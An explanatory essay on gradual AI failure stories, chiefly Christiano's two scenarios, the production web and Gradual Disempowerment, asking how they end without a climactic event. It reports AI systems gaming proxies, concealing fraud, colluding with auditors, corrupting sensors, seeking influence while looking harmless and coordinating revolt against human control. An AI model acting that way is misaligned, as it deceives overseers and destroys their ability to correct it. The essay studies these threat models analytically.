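# How Gradual AI Failure Stories End Without a Climactic Event

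## What is a gradual AI failure story, and what counts as its ending?

A gradual failure story is an account of AI catastrophe in which people lose control of their society through many small steps, with no decisive takeover. Several AI risk researchers have written such stories, most of them since 2019. In a typical one, companies and governments hand one task after another to AI systems because they do the work better or more cheaply. The economy grows and elections and courts continue, but at some point people no longer decide the direction of any of this. Some stories end with humanity comfortable, some with humanity extinct, and some leave it unclear how bad things are.

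The more familiar kind of AI catastrophe ends in a takeover. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes the stereotype as a powerful and malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed recent example, told month by month. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4, the best system of a fictional American company, may be working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using it. In the branch that follows this vote, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the AIs have taken over by 2030.

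A reader can pinpoint that vote and the takeover. A climactic event is a single datable occurrence that settles the outcome within the story, such as a coup, an attack or a collapse. A gradual failure story has no such event, only a last state, which is the condition of humanity and its institutions when the story stops.

A slow build-up alone does not put a story in this class, because the story can still end in a climactic event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes sudden loss of control, which one capable AI causes more or less directly, from gradual loss of control, which comes out of many agents interacting. Even the gradual kind can continue until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". Chin's historical parallel is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which came after traders had spent years moving to automated high-frequency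 trading. US share indices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, and rebounded, all in less than half an hour. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk with an "accumulative" kind, in which smaller harms pile up until they pass a critical threshold. Accounts like these have gradual causes and, quite possibly, a climax, and the harder case is a story whose ending is gradual too.

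### Alignment and proxy goals

These stories describe a loss of alignment, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. The paper applies the word to institutions as well as to AI. A customer-service program, for example, is aligned to the extent that it solves customers' problems as the customers and the company would wish, and misaligned if it has learned to close complaints without solving anything.

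Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show how an institution can serve people. People in rich countries can reliably buy one because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyers have earned money elsewhere. The arrangement serves human wants because it depends on human work and spending, not because anyone designed it to be kind. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit support for this alignment, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, from implicit support, which exists because economies and states have needed people in order to function. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, whatever its rulers feel about them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove the implicit support by making human labour and thought unnecessary,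 though they do not argue that present institutions are just. Much of the explicit support would go too, since strikes have no leverage when nobody needs the workers.

A society can therefore drift away from human interests even while every AI system in it follows its instructions. This is one reason these stories can lack a climactic event, since they don't need a moment when an AI betrays people.

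The other common mechanism is the proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for something people care about but can't easily measure. Christiano's examples include reported crime as a proxy for actual crime, and wealth on paper as a proxy for real control over resources. A police force judged by the number of reported burglaries can lower it by preventing burglaries or by making them harder to report. Trial and error will find whichever method works, and machine learning allows far more trial and error than any human office could manage. Christiano expects people to notice such failures and fix the proxies for a while, until the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning.

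Proxies also affect how an ending looks to the people in the story, who use them to judge the condition of their society. Because the proxies no longer track what they were meant to measure, the final state can look excellent on every chart that anyone consults.

### Existential catastrophe without a death toll

Whether a comfortable final state counts as a catastrophe depends on how the word is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Extinction is the most obvious way for that to happen, but Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a dystopia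 in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a form with little or no value.

On either definition, the catastrophe can be complete while everyone is still alive. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) makes this point with a graph of world population over the past century, on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely register. He argues that an existential catastrophe is especially bad because it destroys the future, not because it would show up on such a graph as a sudden drop in population or quality of life. Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. Even if people stayed as well off as they are now, humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential if they could no longer direct the economy's resources towards ends they had chosen.

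Whether a failure counts as an ending depends mostly on whether it is permanent. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover, and Ord sets aside new dark ages for the same reason. A gradual failure story therefore has to persuade its reader that people have lost control and that they will never get it back. The second is much harder to show than the first when the story stops in a prosperous year with institutions still standing.

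People can stay in a condition nobody wants because each person does better by going along with it than by resisting alone. Ord calls this an "undesired" dystopia, a category explained in the dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The entry borrows a hypothetical example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the rules but follow them. Competition between companies or states, which drives most gradual failure stories, is a less extreme version of the same trap.

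Philosophers have not settled the definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves surveys the options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, including whether to define it as a loss of potential or of expected value. It is also unclear who counts as "humanity". Ord would include any new moral agents that humans give rise to, as Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes. A reader who thinks AI systems might be worthy heirs could accept every event in a gradual failure story and still deny that it ends in catastrophe.

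Ord's usage is also awkward here. Kasirzadeh quotes him as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which these stories leave out. His definition can perhaps still fit them if the decisive event is the loss of the last chance to recover. That loss need not be noticeable when it happens, and it might come decades before any visible harm.

### Bostrom's whimpers

A 2002 paper by Bostrom sorts existential disasters into four classes. "Bangs" are relatively sudden extinctions. In "crunches" human life continues, but humanity never develops into what he calls posthumanity, a far more capable successor to present human life. In "shrieks" posthumanity arises, but in a very narrow and undesirable form. In "whimpers", the gradual class, a posthuman civilisation arises, then evolves "gradually but irrevocably" until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree.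 He thought two whimpers had significant probability. One was conquest by aliens, which he was content to leave to future generations. The other was evolutionary competition eroding human potential, or even core human values.

Bostrom argued that a whimper of the second kind needs attention now, even though it might take a very long time, because "near-term choices may determine whether we will go down a track" that leads there inevitably. Once the competition is under way, it could be difficult or impossible to stop, so the only feasible remedy may be to keep it from starting. A catastrophe can therefore become inevitable before anyone suffers from it. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's remark about near-term choices as a forerunner of their own argument.

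Gradual AI failure stories fit Bostrom's "whimper" class imperfectly, because that class presupposes a posthuman civilisation. Most of the stories instead describe ordinary humans living beside an automated economy that has outgrown them, which is partly what Bostrom calls a "crunch". Christiano's 2019 phrase "going out with a whimper" refers more narrowly to a slow loss of human influence, not to Bostrom's class.

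### Four features of an ending

If a story has no climactic event, its ending has to be described in some other way. Four features do most of the work:

- the narrator's position in time, during the decline or after it;
- the last state;
- recognition, the moment (if there is one) when people in the story generally agree that control has been lost;
- the last chance of recovery, where recovery means that people regain the ability to steer society's large systems after losing some of it.

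An invented town illustrates how a community can lose its independence while its residents remain well provided for. Its only employer is a sawmill with 800 workers. In the first year the owners install scanners that grade the timber, in the third they buy software that plans the shifts, and by the end of the sixth year, robots do the cutting and stacking. The owners sack nobody, but they pay people well to retire early and don't replace them. In the eighth year the council, short of revenue, accepts an annual grant from the mill. By the fifteenth year, only twenty people work at the mill, every household gets a cheque, and the school has a new roof. The council still meets every month, but the grant covers nine-tenths of its budget, and the council has not refused the owners anything for years.

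The last state is the town in that fifteenth year, when it is well off but has no say over the source of its livelihood. Household income, the council's proxy for how the town is doing, is the highest it has ever been. A few residents have complained throughout, but the town never agrees at any meeting that it has lost control, so there is no recognition.

The last chance of recovery is harder to date because it depends on whose powers are considered. For the workers it came around the sixth year, while a strike could still stop the saws. The council had a little longer, since it could have taxed the mill or refused it planning permission until the council came to depend on the grant. A national government might be able to step in even now. This variation is one reason people dispute the phrase "point of no return".

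What readers learn also depends on who tells the story. A retired clerk looking back from the twentieth year can name the strike that might have worked, but readers of a diary that breaks off in the seventh year learn only that the mill has gone quiet and the money is good. If the owners had shut the mill one day in the tenth year, the story would have a climactic event, and readers would probably think the town was lost that day, though it had lost its bargaining power years before. The comparison with AI fails in one important respect, because a town has a government above it and there are other places to live, while the AI stories mostly concern the whole world.

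### The main texts

Four texts have shaped the genre. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like* in March 2019. It describes both the slow whimper and a sudden breakdown that he called "going out with a bang". On 31 March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which introduced the "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another and need no human input. Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a story he had written a few months earlier, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), about a society that keeps improving its instruments for detecting trouble until it can no longer understand them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, from January 2025, is more a paper than a story. It describes how people lose influence through the economy, culture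 and the state, and separates outcomes in which they stay rich from those in which they cannot meet basic needs.

These are arguments in story form, and nobody has tested their accuracy as forecasts. Christiano wrote in 2019 that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. He opened the 2021 story by saying that its outcome was worse than he expected, and that it was set in a world where alignment was somewhat harder and society more competent than he expected. Critch wrote three versions of the production web story, changing which jobs were automated first and how the banks responded, to show that competitive pressure leads to the same outcome each time. Kulveit and colleagues quote him in 2024 giving a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, though this is a personal estimate with no track record behind it.

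Takeover scenarios have a similar purpose. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote that scenario, explains that a concrete story gives other people something to dispute step by step. So the useful test of a gradual failure story is whether its mechanism would still produce its ending if the details were different.

Readers also bring a bias to that test, which Bostrom called "good-story bias" in 2002. People get their sense of what is realistic partly from films and novels, so they overrate futures that would make a good plot. He suggested giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. A catastrophe with no climax makes a poor plot by most standards, so following his advice means giving it slightly more credence. But this only corrects a reader's first impression and is not evidence that the mechanism works. Contented dystopias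 can also attract many readers, and Bostrom's own example of a static world order that ends human progress is the novel *Brave New World*.

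## How does "going out with a whimper" end?

Christiano's *What failure looks like* has two parts that end differently. In Part I, "going out with a whimper", people slowly lose influence over a society that pursues whatever it can measure, until they have no real ability to steer it. The story then skips far ahead and stops without a final event, so this is a fade-out ending. In Part II, "going out with a bang", AI systems that seek influence for themselves cause a breakdown from which people cannot recover. Both parts describe what might happen if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want. Christiano also assumed that AI would be in wide use before anything went badly wrong. If progress were much faster, he expected something closer to the stereotypical sudden takeover.

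### How easily measured goals win

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would build the society he wants is harder. No quick result shows whether the help was good, so the helper has to understand why the advice should lead to a good outcome. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because more trial and error helps mainly where results are quick to measure. Human discussion of what the future should be like now has real power to steer society, but he expects it to weaken relative to reasoning honed by trial and error.

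The proxies then stop matching the goals they stood for. Companies pursue profit mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Lawmakers appear to be solving problems, while the public becomes less and less able to see what the problems are. Investors own ever more profitable companies on paper, and some of them try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into believing they have.

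Policing shows the whole sequence, and the early stages don't require AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' promotion and pay. Cities at first became much safer, but officers also left crimes unrecorded or misreported them, and they targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to raise their activity figures. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke took these numbers from a podcast, so they are rough, but they suggest that only about half of the reported fall was real.

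Suppose a city hands this work to AI. The council notices that the system is discouraging victims from filing reports, so it switches to a survey of how safe residents feel. That helps until the system finds ways to influence the answers, perhaps by keeping bad news about the police out of circulation. The council appoints inspectors, but they cannot keep up with thousands of automated decisions a day, so it buys a second AI to do the inspecting, which it also has to choose by measured results. At this point, in Christiano's account, people can no longer work out the repairs by reasoning. The repairs have to be found by trial and error, which again pursues something easy to measure, though perhaps over a longer period. In his ending, the public has a false sense of security, and law enforcement hides its failures, suppresses complaints and coerces citizens.

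Simple systems could do some of this. Clarke imagines a police AI that tries only to minimise complaints by the end of each day, and therefore better protects people who don't complain.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* offers a counterexample, from the early days of computing, to the idea that people would let a bad proxy get that far. The mathematician George Dantzig, who had invented a practical method for solving optimisation problems, used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer chose. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to using common sense.

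The story is a good reason to doubt that people will obey absurd instructions for long, but Dantzig could judge the answer by reading the menu. A resident who wants to know whether the whole city is safer has to rely on figures, and in Part I the people and systems that produce them are all under pressure to make them look good. CompStat's distortions became known partly because officers could talk about them. Clarke thinks that machine-learning systems may be harder to catch. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, partly disagreed, replying that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains. He thinks that replacing officers one by one need not make a police force more opaque, but that replacing the whole force with a single system probably would.

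### An ending that nobody agrees on

Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that as this world goes wrong, there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. Many ordinary people still have a vague sense that something is wrong, and they may push hard for reform, but mostly without knowing what to reform. Some states do slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Because looking prosperous is one of the goals the system optimises for, the states that carry on look even better by comparison.

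Intellectual elites remain unsure whether this is a failure, and they have decent reasons. People really are getting richer for a while, and the forces taking control away from them resemble things every society has lived with, such as corporate lobbying. Christiano also considers it legitimate to argue that the AI systems' long-term purposes are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Better information would therefore not necessarily lead people to recognize a failure, since well-informed people could disagree about whether the same facts amount to one.

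In the comments under *What failure looks like*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Part I described a future catastrophe or just current events. This ambiguity somewhat supports Christiano's point about recognition, but it also makes the story hard to test, because a description that already fits the present cannot easily turn out false. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, thought the problems were perennial and that AI might make them better or worse. Christiano conceded that AI does not have to chase measurable goals. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with technology that tries many things and does more of what works.

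The last sentence of Part I describes a much later time, when humanity has spread through the stars. By then, humanity's current values are "just one of many forces in the world", and not a particularly strong one. Humanity still exists, and its values still have some influence.

Christiano does not say whether the people in this scenario are happy. He lists reported life satisfaction among the proxies that can diverge from a good life, so high survey scores would not show that people were living well. He also does not say who governs. No one abolishes the legislatures or the police, and no new ruler appears, but human control over the levers of power becomes less and less effective. He leaves out the AI systems' own experience too. Eli Tyre commented that in this scenario it matters a great deal whether they are suffering or enjoying themselves.

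With so much missing, the ending is compatible with very different futures. Clarke lists four:

- Humans become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly go extinct, as insect species do now.
- Medicine cures disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds.
- Life is better than today, but human values are one force among many and people can use only 1% of the resources that humanity could have reached in space.
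- Life is much better than today, because people corrected the proxies along the way until they captured much of what matters, though humanity still falls short of its full potential.

Clarke thinks Christiano had the 1% future in mind, but sees no clear reason why it should be the most likely. Two of the four futures are better than the present, so readers who disagree about whether the ending is terrible or tolerable may be picturing different futures.

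The text is a little more definite about recovery, though it gives no dates. For a while, people understand how the proxies fail and can repair them. Later they lose that understanding, and their reforms go in the wrong directions. The optimising systems "eventually" oppose large-scale repairs, but only after that. So for a period, the only obstacle to regaining control is that people don't know how.

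### How the whimper can turn into the bang

In Part I, the trouble comes from systems that pursue the measurable goals people gave them, while the systems in Part II seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because that is a good way to gain more of it. Its developers therefore can't easily tell it from a system that simply does the job, and giving more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward rewards seeming straightforward. Once human overseers can't out-think the systems they oversee, they have to automate the oversight, and the overseeing systems come under the same pressure. Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking systems would arise, but he found it very plausible that they would do so by default. If they became entrenched, he expected "a rapid phase transition" out of the world of Part I.

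Misbehaving isn't worthwhile for influence-seeking systems while people could still recover from it, so they make themselves useful and look harmless. That changes once society could no longer survive a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Christiano thought such a failure would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is already weak. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. Others then face conditions unlike any in their training and fail as well, and frightened people cause further failures. The result is a lot of obvious destruction, along with powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably can't get rid of.

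The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that so many systems would turn at once. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose, and so would have reason to police each other. Today's world might be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at the same time, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that many military commanders broke away during China's warlord era without a strong pact between them. Ngo later reread *What failure looks like* and lowered his confidence in the scenario. Christiano had not explained what would make a failure irrecoverable, such as AI control of armies or basic infrastructure, or how well the systems would need to cooperate.

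Christiano dealt with the cooperation problem more fully in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). An AI system that rebels alone will fail, because other systems will oppose it or alert people. But if each system expects the rest to rebel, each does better by joining. Obedience and rebellion are therefore both stable, much as in a human revolt. A shock such as a war could tip the systems from obedience into rebellion, and each defection would make the next one safer. He called this fairly plausible, in the "tens of percent", rather than very likely. Christiano explains how a revolt could spread without a prior agreement, but he still doesn't say how much AI must control for a revolt to succeed.

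The 2019 post also has a "bloodless" version, in which armies, police forces and bureaucracies become so automated that human control depends on a complicated system. One day military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect. They may panic and respond forcefully, but the response runs into the same problem. The leaders had already lost control before they gave the order, so its failure is not a climactic event, even though a historian could date it. Unlike Part I, this ending has a moment of recognition, at least among the people at the top, but it comes too late to help them. Christiano added that influence-seeking systems might also work legally or through manipulation, in which case there might not even be a disobeyed order.

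The violent ending may also never come. Wei Dai suggested that influence-seeking systems might expect to gain most of the universe anyway and see no reason to "rock the boat" by taking what people have left. Humanity could then keep its remaining wealth and institutions indefinitely. He considered this almost as bad as the violent ending, because humanity would still lose nearly everything it might have done with the universe.

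### Why fixing small failures can remove the warnings

The people in Part II broadly understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive. They may do little until they get a clear warning shot, a failure that frightens everyone but is small enough to survive. Christiano worries that competent authorities will prevent that warning by dealing with small failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs or a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources. If they deal with all the small failures this well, they may never see a medium-sized one, and the next failure they face could be unrecoverable.

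In his 2023 talk, Christiano described how training could make this worse. If an AI system wrecks the server it runs on and its developers train it not to do that again, it might learn to behave, or it might learn to misbehave only when nobody will be able to penalise it afterwards. Either lesson avoids the penalty, and Christiano said it was unclear which one training would produce. If it produces the second, every correction teaches AI systems to avoid the limited misbehaviour that people can still respond to.

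Warnings that do arrive may not have much effect. Christiano predicted that if a language model threatened to murder a user's family, people would go on using language models. Clarke adds that if change is too fast, the first warning may be the catastrophe itself, and if it is too slow, people can ignore the warnings, as they have with climate change. Clarke leans towards thinking that faster is worse, since institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed. More hopefully, Christiano said in the talk that he expected researchers to produce fairly compelling laboratory demonstrations of the problem if it is real, although people would need some imagination to connect them to the outside world.

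### How long Part I lasts

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, complained in the comments that Christiano's phrasing misled readers about the outcome. He cited a Vox article whose writer thought Part I was about human irrelevance and didn't realise that robot armies might seize control in either part. In Shulman's view, badly aligned AI systems would eventually control military force and take everything from humanity, which could not fight back even if it were united.

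Christiano agreed about Part II. For Part I, he thought developers could probably build AI that avoids killing people, for instance by having it choose actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video. Once society had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and people could see the problem only by understanding facts too complicated for anyone to follow. He conceded that Part I was "misleading" about time, because it described the last moments in which people could have avoided doom, and those moments might be brief to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) in 2050, it's not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He said the sentence about spreading through the stars was the most misleading. He thought a robot takeover would follow shortly after things went badly wrong, perhaps within about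 a year.

Christiano had in mind a short period of decline before a takeover, but the post omits the takeover and jumps ahead to space colonization. Anyone who reads only the post will imagine a gentle decline lasting centuries.

Shulman doubted that even the short period would be stable. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, but that if they had lost the power to undo it, they would lose nearly everything. He could imagine a mixed outcome in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control. A commenter called SoerenMind objected that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so their help would be useful only where people could check it. Shah was more optimistic and somewhat expected people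 to solve the problems of Part I by default, because AI could also strengthen human reasoning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI helps people understand the world faster than it makes the world hard to understand.

### Is Part I an existential catastrophe by itself?

Clarke argues that because humanity survives in Part I, the scenario is an existential catastrophe in its own right only if humanity gets permanently stuck there. Clarke proposes five mechanisms. Competition puts any single company or police department that gives up its AI at a disadvantage. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. Good figures on every measured goal make it hard to argue that anything is wrong. These three could delay a response for a long time, and the other two could make the delay permanent. People become dependent on AI as medical and law schools close because AI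 does the work, and the AI systems themselves resist correction.

Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were its only people, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over its future. Each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns, because tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars, but together the sales were ruinous. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Broken agreements, confiscation and war followed. The peaceful early decades resemble Part I, but the later ones suggest that such a decline may not stay peaceful. The later decades also involved a rival people with its own aims, which simple proxy-chasing systems might lack. Clarke calls the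 historical evidence far from decisive.

Shah thought that dependence and opposition were the main reasons to expect permanence. Dependence seems the weaker reason, because a society that can't do without AI could still replace a bad system with a better one, provided it could tell them apart and the old one didn't resist. That leaves opposition as the main reason, and Christiano later took much the same view. A comment under *What failure looks like* quotes him as saying that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in", and that he counts the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of power-seeking. If he is right, the whimper becomes permanent mainly through the AI behaviour that Part II describes.

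*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces estimates that Christiano gave in 2023. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. This consisted of 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for additional extinction risk, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other failures, including a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. Given his remark about power-seeking, he would presumably count most of the whimper as takeover, even though it sounds like a dystopia. The figures are personal guesses and give little indication of how quiet a takeover would be.

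### Changes that people can no longer roll back

In December 2021 Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, asked Christiano why people couldn't just take work back from AI systems that were doing it badly. Christiano said that if nothing else could do the work as efficiently, people would have nobody else to give it to, and agreeing to do without AI would be a very hard coordination problem. People might also be unsure for a long time whether things were going well. He imagined 10 billion humans living alongside 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. By the time people decided that this arrangement was a mistake, the systems might have seized control of how work gets reassigned. Eventually, he said, people would be unable to reverse the changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would not want them to.

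Christiano's default picture of what follows was still quiet. The world "gradually" drifts off the rails, and people have less and less idea of what is going on. He compared them to somebody very rich on paper who gives instructions to subordinates but somehow never gets results, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible. In this bloodless ending, there isn't even a clear act of disobedience. He thought this was the most likely form of failure mainly because he didn't expect people to push back very hard. If they did, and alignment had gone badly wrong, he expected something more like violent conflict.

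## What if the final breakdown leaves no trace?

The decline that Christiano described in 2019 fades out without a final event. His 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, has a violent one, in which machines take control of the channels through which people learn about the world and stop or kill anyone who would interfere. But every report still shows that all is well, so the people in the story have no record of the breakdown.

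The "outer" in the title refers to outer alignment, the problem of training AI on a goal that captures what people want. Inner alignment is the further problem of making sure that the AI adopts that goal. In this story, inner alignment is surprisingly easy. The AI systems learn to do what their training rewards, which is to produce results that people will judge to be good, and none of them has a hidden purpose of its own. The disaster happens because people can judge a world to be good when it isn't.

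### What people can still do at each stage

At first, people understand what is happening. AI systems run factories and shipping, invest money, design drones and build the next AI systems. Investors don't know whether it is a bubble, but they can see the solar farms are real. The American defence establishment has no idea what a war would now look like. It mainly wants to keep the boom going as fast in the United States as in China, because a country even a few years behind might no longer matter.

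Then the details become too hard to follow, and people judge by results alone. They can't say why one robot design is better than another, but they know the products sell, their investments are growing and American cities survive the war games. Some of these results turn out to be fake. The narrator's AI financial adviser invests in a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications that would reveal it.

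These failures are easy to fix. Suppose an adviser earns a reward whenever the client's balance rises. A Ponzi scheme raises the balance, so the developers add a large penalty for any fraud that comes to light later. The adviser now avoids frauds that somebody will eventually expose. At this stage nearly all frauds are of that kind, so honest investing is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. But the training has never rewarded honesty itself, and a fraud that nobody could expose would carry no penalty.

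People apply the same remedy everywhere, auditing the auditors and installing so many cameras that tampering with one is pointless. The factories mostly make parts for other factories, and human chief executives get their talking points from AI. Many people are frightened, and Christiano compares their position to riding an accelerating train that is already too fast to jump off. People still understand enough to shut everything down, or at least to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. But no country can do that alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can give it good forecasts of what would happen if it tried. Life is also improving, so it isn't clear what harm a shutdown would prevent.

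The remedies still work for a while. Cities face the prospect of drones that rob, kidnap and extort and can't be traced to an owner. Before this gets very bad, new rules and extensive surveillance make the attacks traceable, and states sign treaties against the worst abuses. Nobody understands how the rules or treaties work, but people believe they are working because nobody is dying.

Next, people lose the ability to tell a real warning from a false one. AI watchdogs could once explain why a development was dangerous, and people acted on the explanations. Later, people can no longer check the explanations. Sceptical AI auditors always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand, while other auditors report none. Inspectors who take a factory apart can't tell whether it makes consumer goods or weapons without asking another AI. People have heard so many alarms that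 they ignore them all.

Finally, the systems that report trouble fail, in a way that "leaves no trace on any of our reports".

### Why the only disaster left is an invisible one

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people and their machines have become so good at preventing visible catastrophes that there is basically no chance of one. If a disaster were going to show up on camera, it would also show up in the forecasts, and people would change course. They can also stop any machine that tries to seize power and cause visible trouble. These precautions leave only disasters that nobody would notice.

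*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) explains this with a "sensory window", meaning everything that the training takes into account, such as human ratings, camera feeds and economic statistics. The AI systems try to make what appears in this window look good, and once they are powerful enough, they can do that more easily by controlling what appears there than by improving the world. Clarke and Martin think the window in Christiano's 2019 whimper is so wide that AI systems could hardly exterminate humanity without it showing, and that there is therefore perhaps an even chance that they leave some people alone. The window in the 2021 story is easier to manipulate, so the point of no return comes sooner and survivors are less likely.

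Christiano's story ends with people "either dead or totally disempowered". When a commenter asked how bad the ending was, he replied that the machines would most likely kill people incidentally while taking over the sensors, or set aside a negligible share of their resources to keep people alive and happy but powerless.

Another reader thought that if "AI" were replaced with "complex financial product", the story would read much like an account of the run-up to the 2007–08 financial crisis. The comparison fits the middle of the story better than the end. Many investors did not understand what they owned and did not mind while it made money, but their losses eventually appeared in the accounts.

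The behaviour of current AI offers more direct evidence for the premise. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks. They often seem to be making the work look good while doing something sloppy. This resembles the fake earnings report, and people can still catch it. This evidence doesn't show whether closer checking will eventually produce honest work or only better concealment.

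### Could people have prevented it by knowing more?

Christiano writes that by the time the catastrophe happens, it doesn't really surprise experts who think about it, and that there was no sudden event people could have avoided "if only we'd known". The experts can't have seen the breakdown in any report, so they must be unsurprised because they have long understood that the reports might be worthless. Their understanding falls short of recognition, which requires general agreement, and there is none here because most people in the story are happy and those who still complain can't prove anything.

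The experts reason that people can use existing sensors to build and protect new ones, but the AI systems doing this work can only optimise what people already measure. To measure more, people have to anticipate a danger by thinking about it, or pick out the one sound warning among many bogus ones. They have always done this slowly, and by the end they are hopelessly slow compared with the automated world. A day's notice of the breakdown would be useless, because nobody could confirm the warning or know how to build a better sensor.

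That argument is convincing about the end of the story but not the middle, when people could still have shut down the automated economy together. They lacked an agreement to do so, and better knowledge would have helped them reach one. A government that expects to fall behind if it stops has a reason to carry on. If the American and Chinese governments had both known that carrying on would destroy them, each would have had a reason to stop and known that the other did too. Each would still have needed to check that the other had complied, but that was probably easier while people could understand what a factory was doing.

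Christiano's replies in the comments support this reading. When one reader suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international halt at that stage, Christiano replied that this was not infeasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. In another reply, he listed several ways people could have escaped, including anticipating the outcome and making deals to avoid it. Anyone who relies only on the experts' view will think the outcome was inevitable, even though preventing it was difficult but possible for some time.

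### Three dates for the loss of recovery

At least three moments in the story could be the last chance of recovery:

- The end of the period in which people understand the system well enough to shut it down by agreement. For one country acting alone, the chance had gone earlier, once stopping meant military irrelevance.
- The time when people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. They might still be able to act after this, but they have no way of knowing when to act or against what.
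- The breakdown itself, when machines stop or kill the people who would intervene.

Christiano doesn't give the year of any of them, and the first two are gradual. He also doesn't say whether the machines would have obeyed a joint order to shut down once people had stopped understanding the warnings. Systems built to prevent reports of trouble might have shut down, or they might only have produced convincing evidence that they had.

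The choice of date also determines whether the story has a climactic event. If recovery was already impossible, the breakdown, however violent, only carries out a settled outcome. The breakdown is climactic if people could still have recovered until that day, although only the narrator and the reader know about it. The experts' lack of surprise favours an earlier date, but the machines have to stop people who would intervene, which suggests that intervention still had some chance of working.

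### How likely Christiano thought it was

Christiano placed *Another (outer) alignment failure story* at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations for each of alignment, society and the outcome. These percentiles can't simply be multiplied to give the story's probability, because harder alignment also makes a bad outcome more likely.

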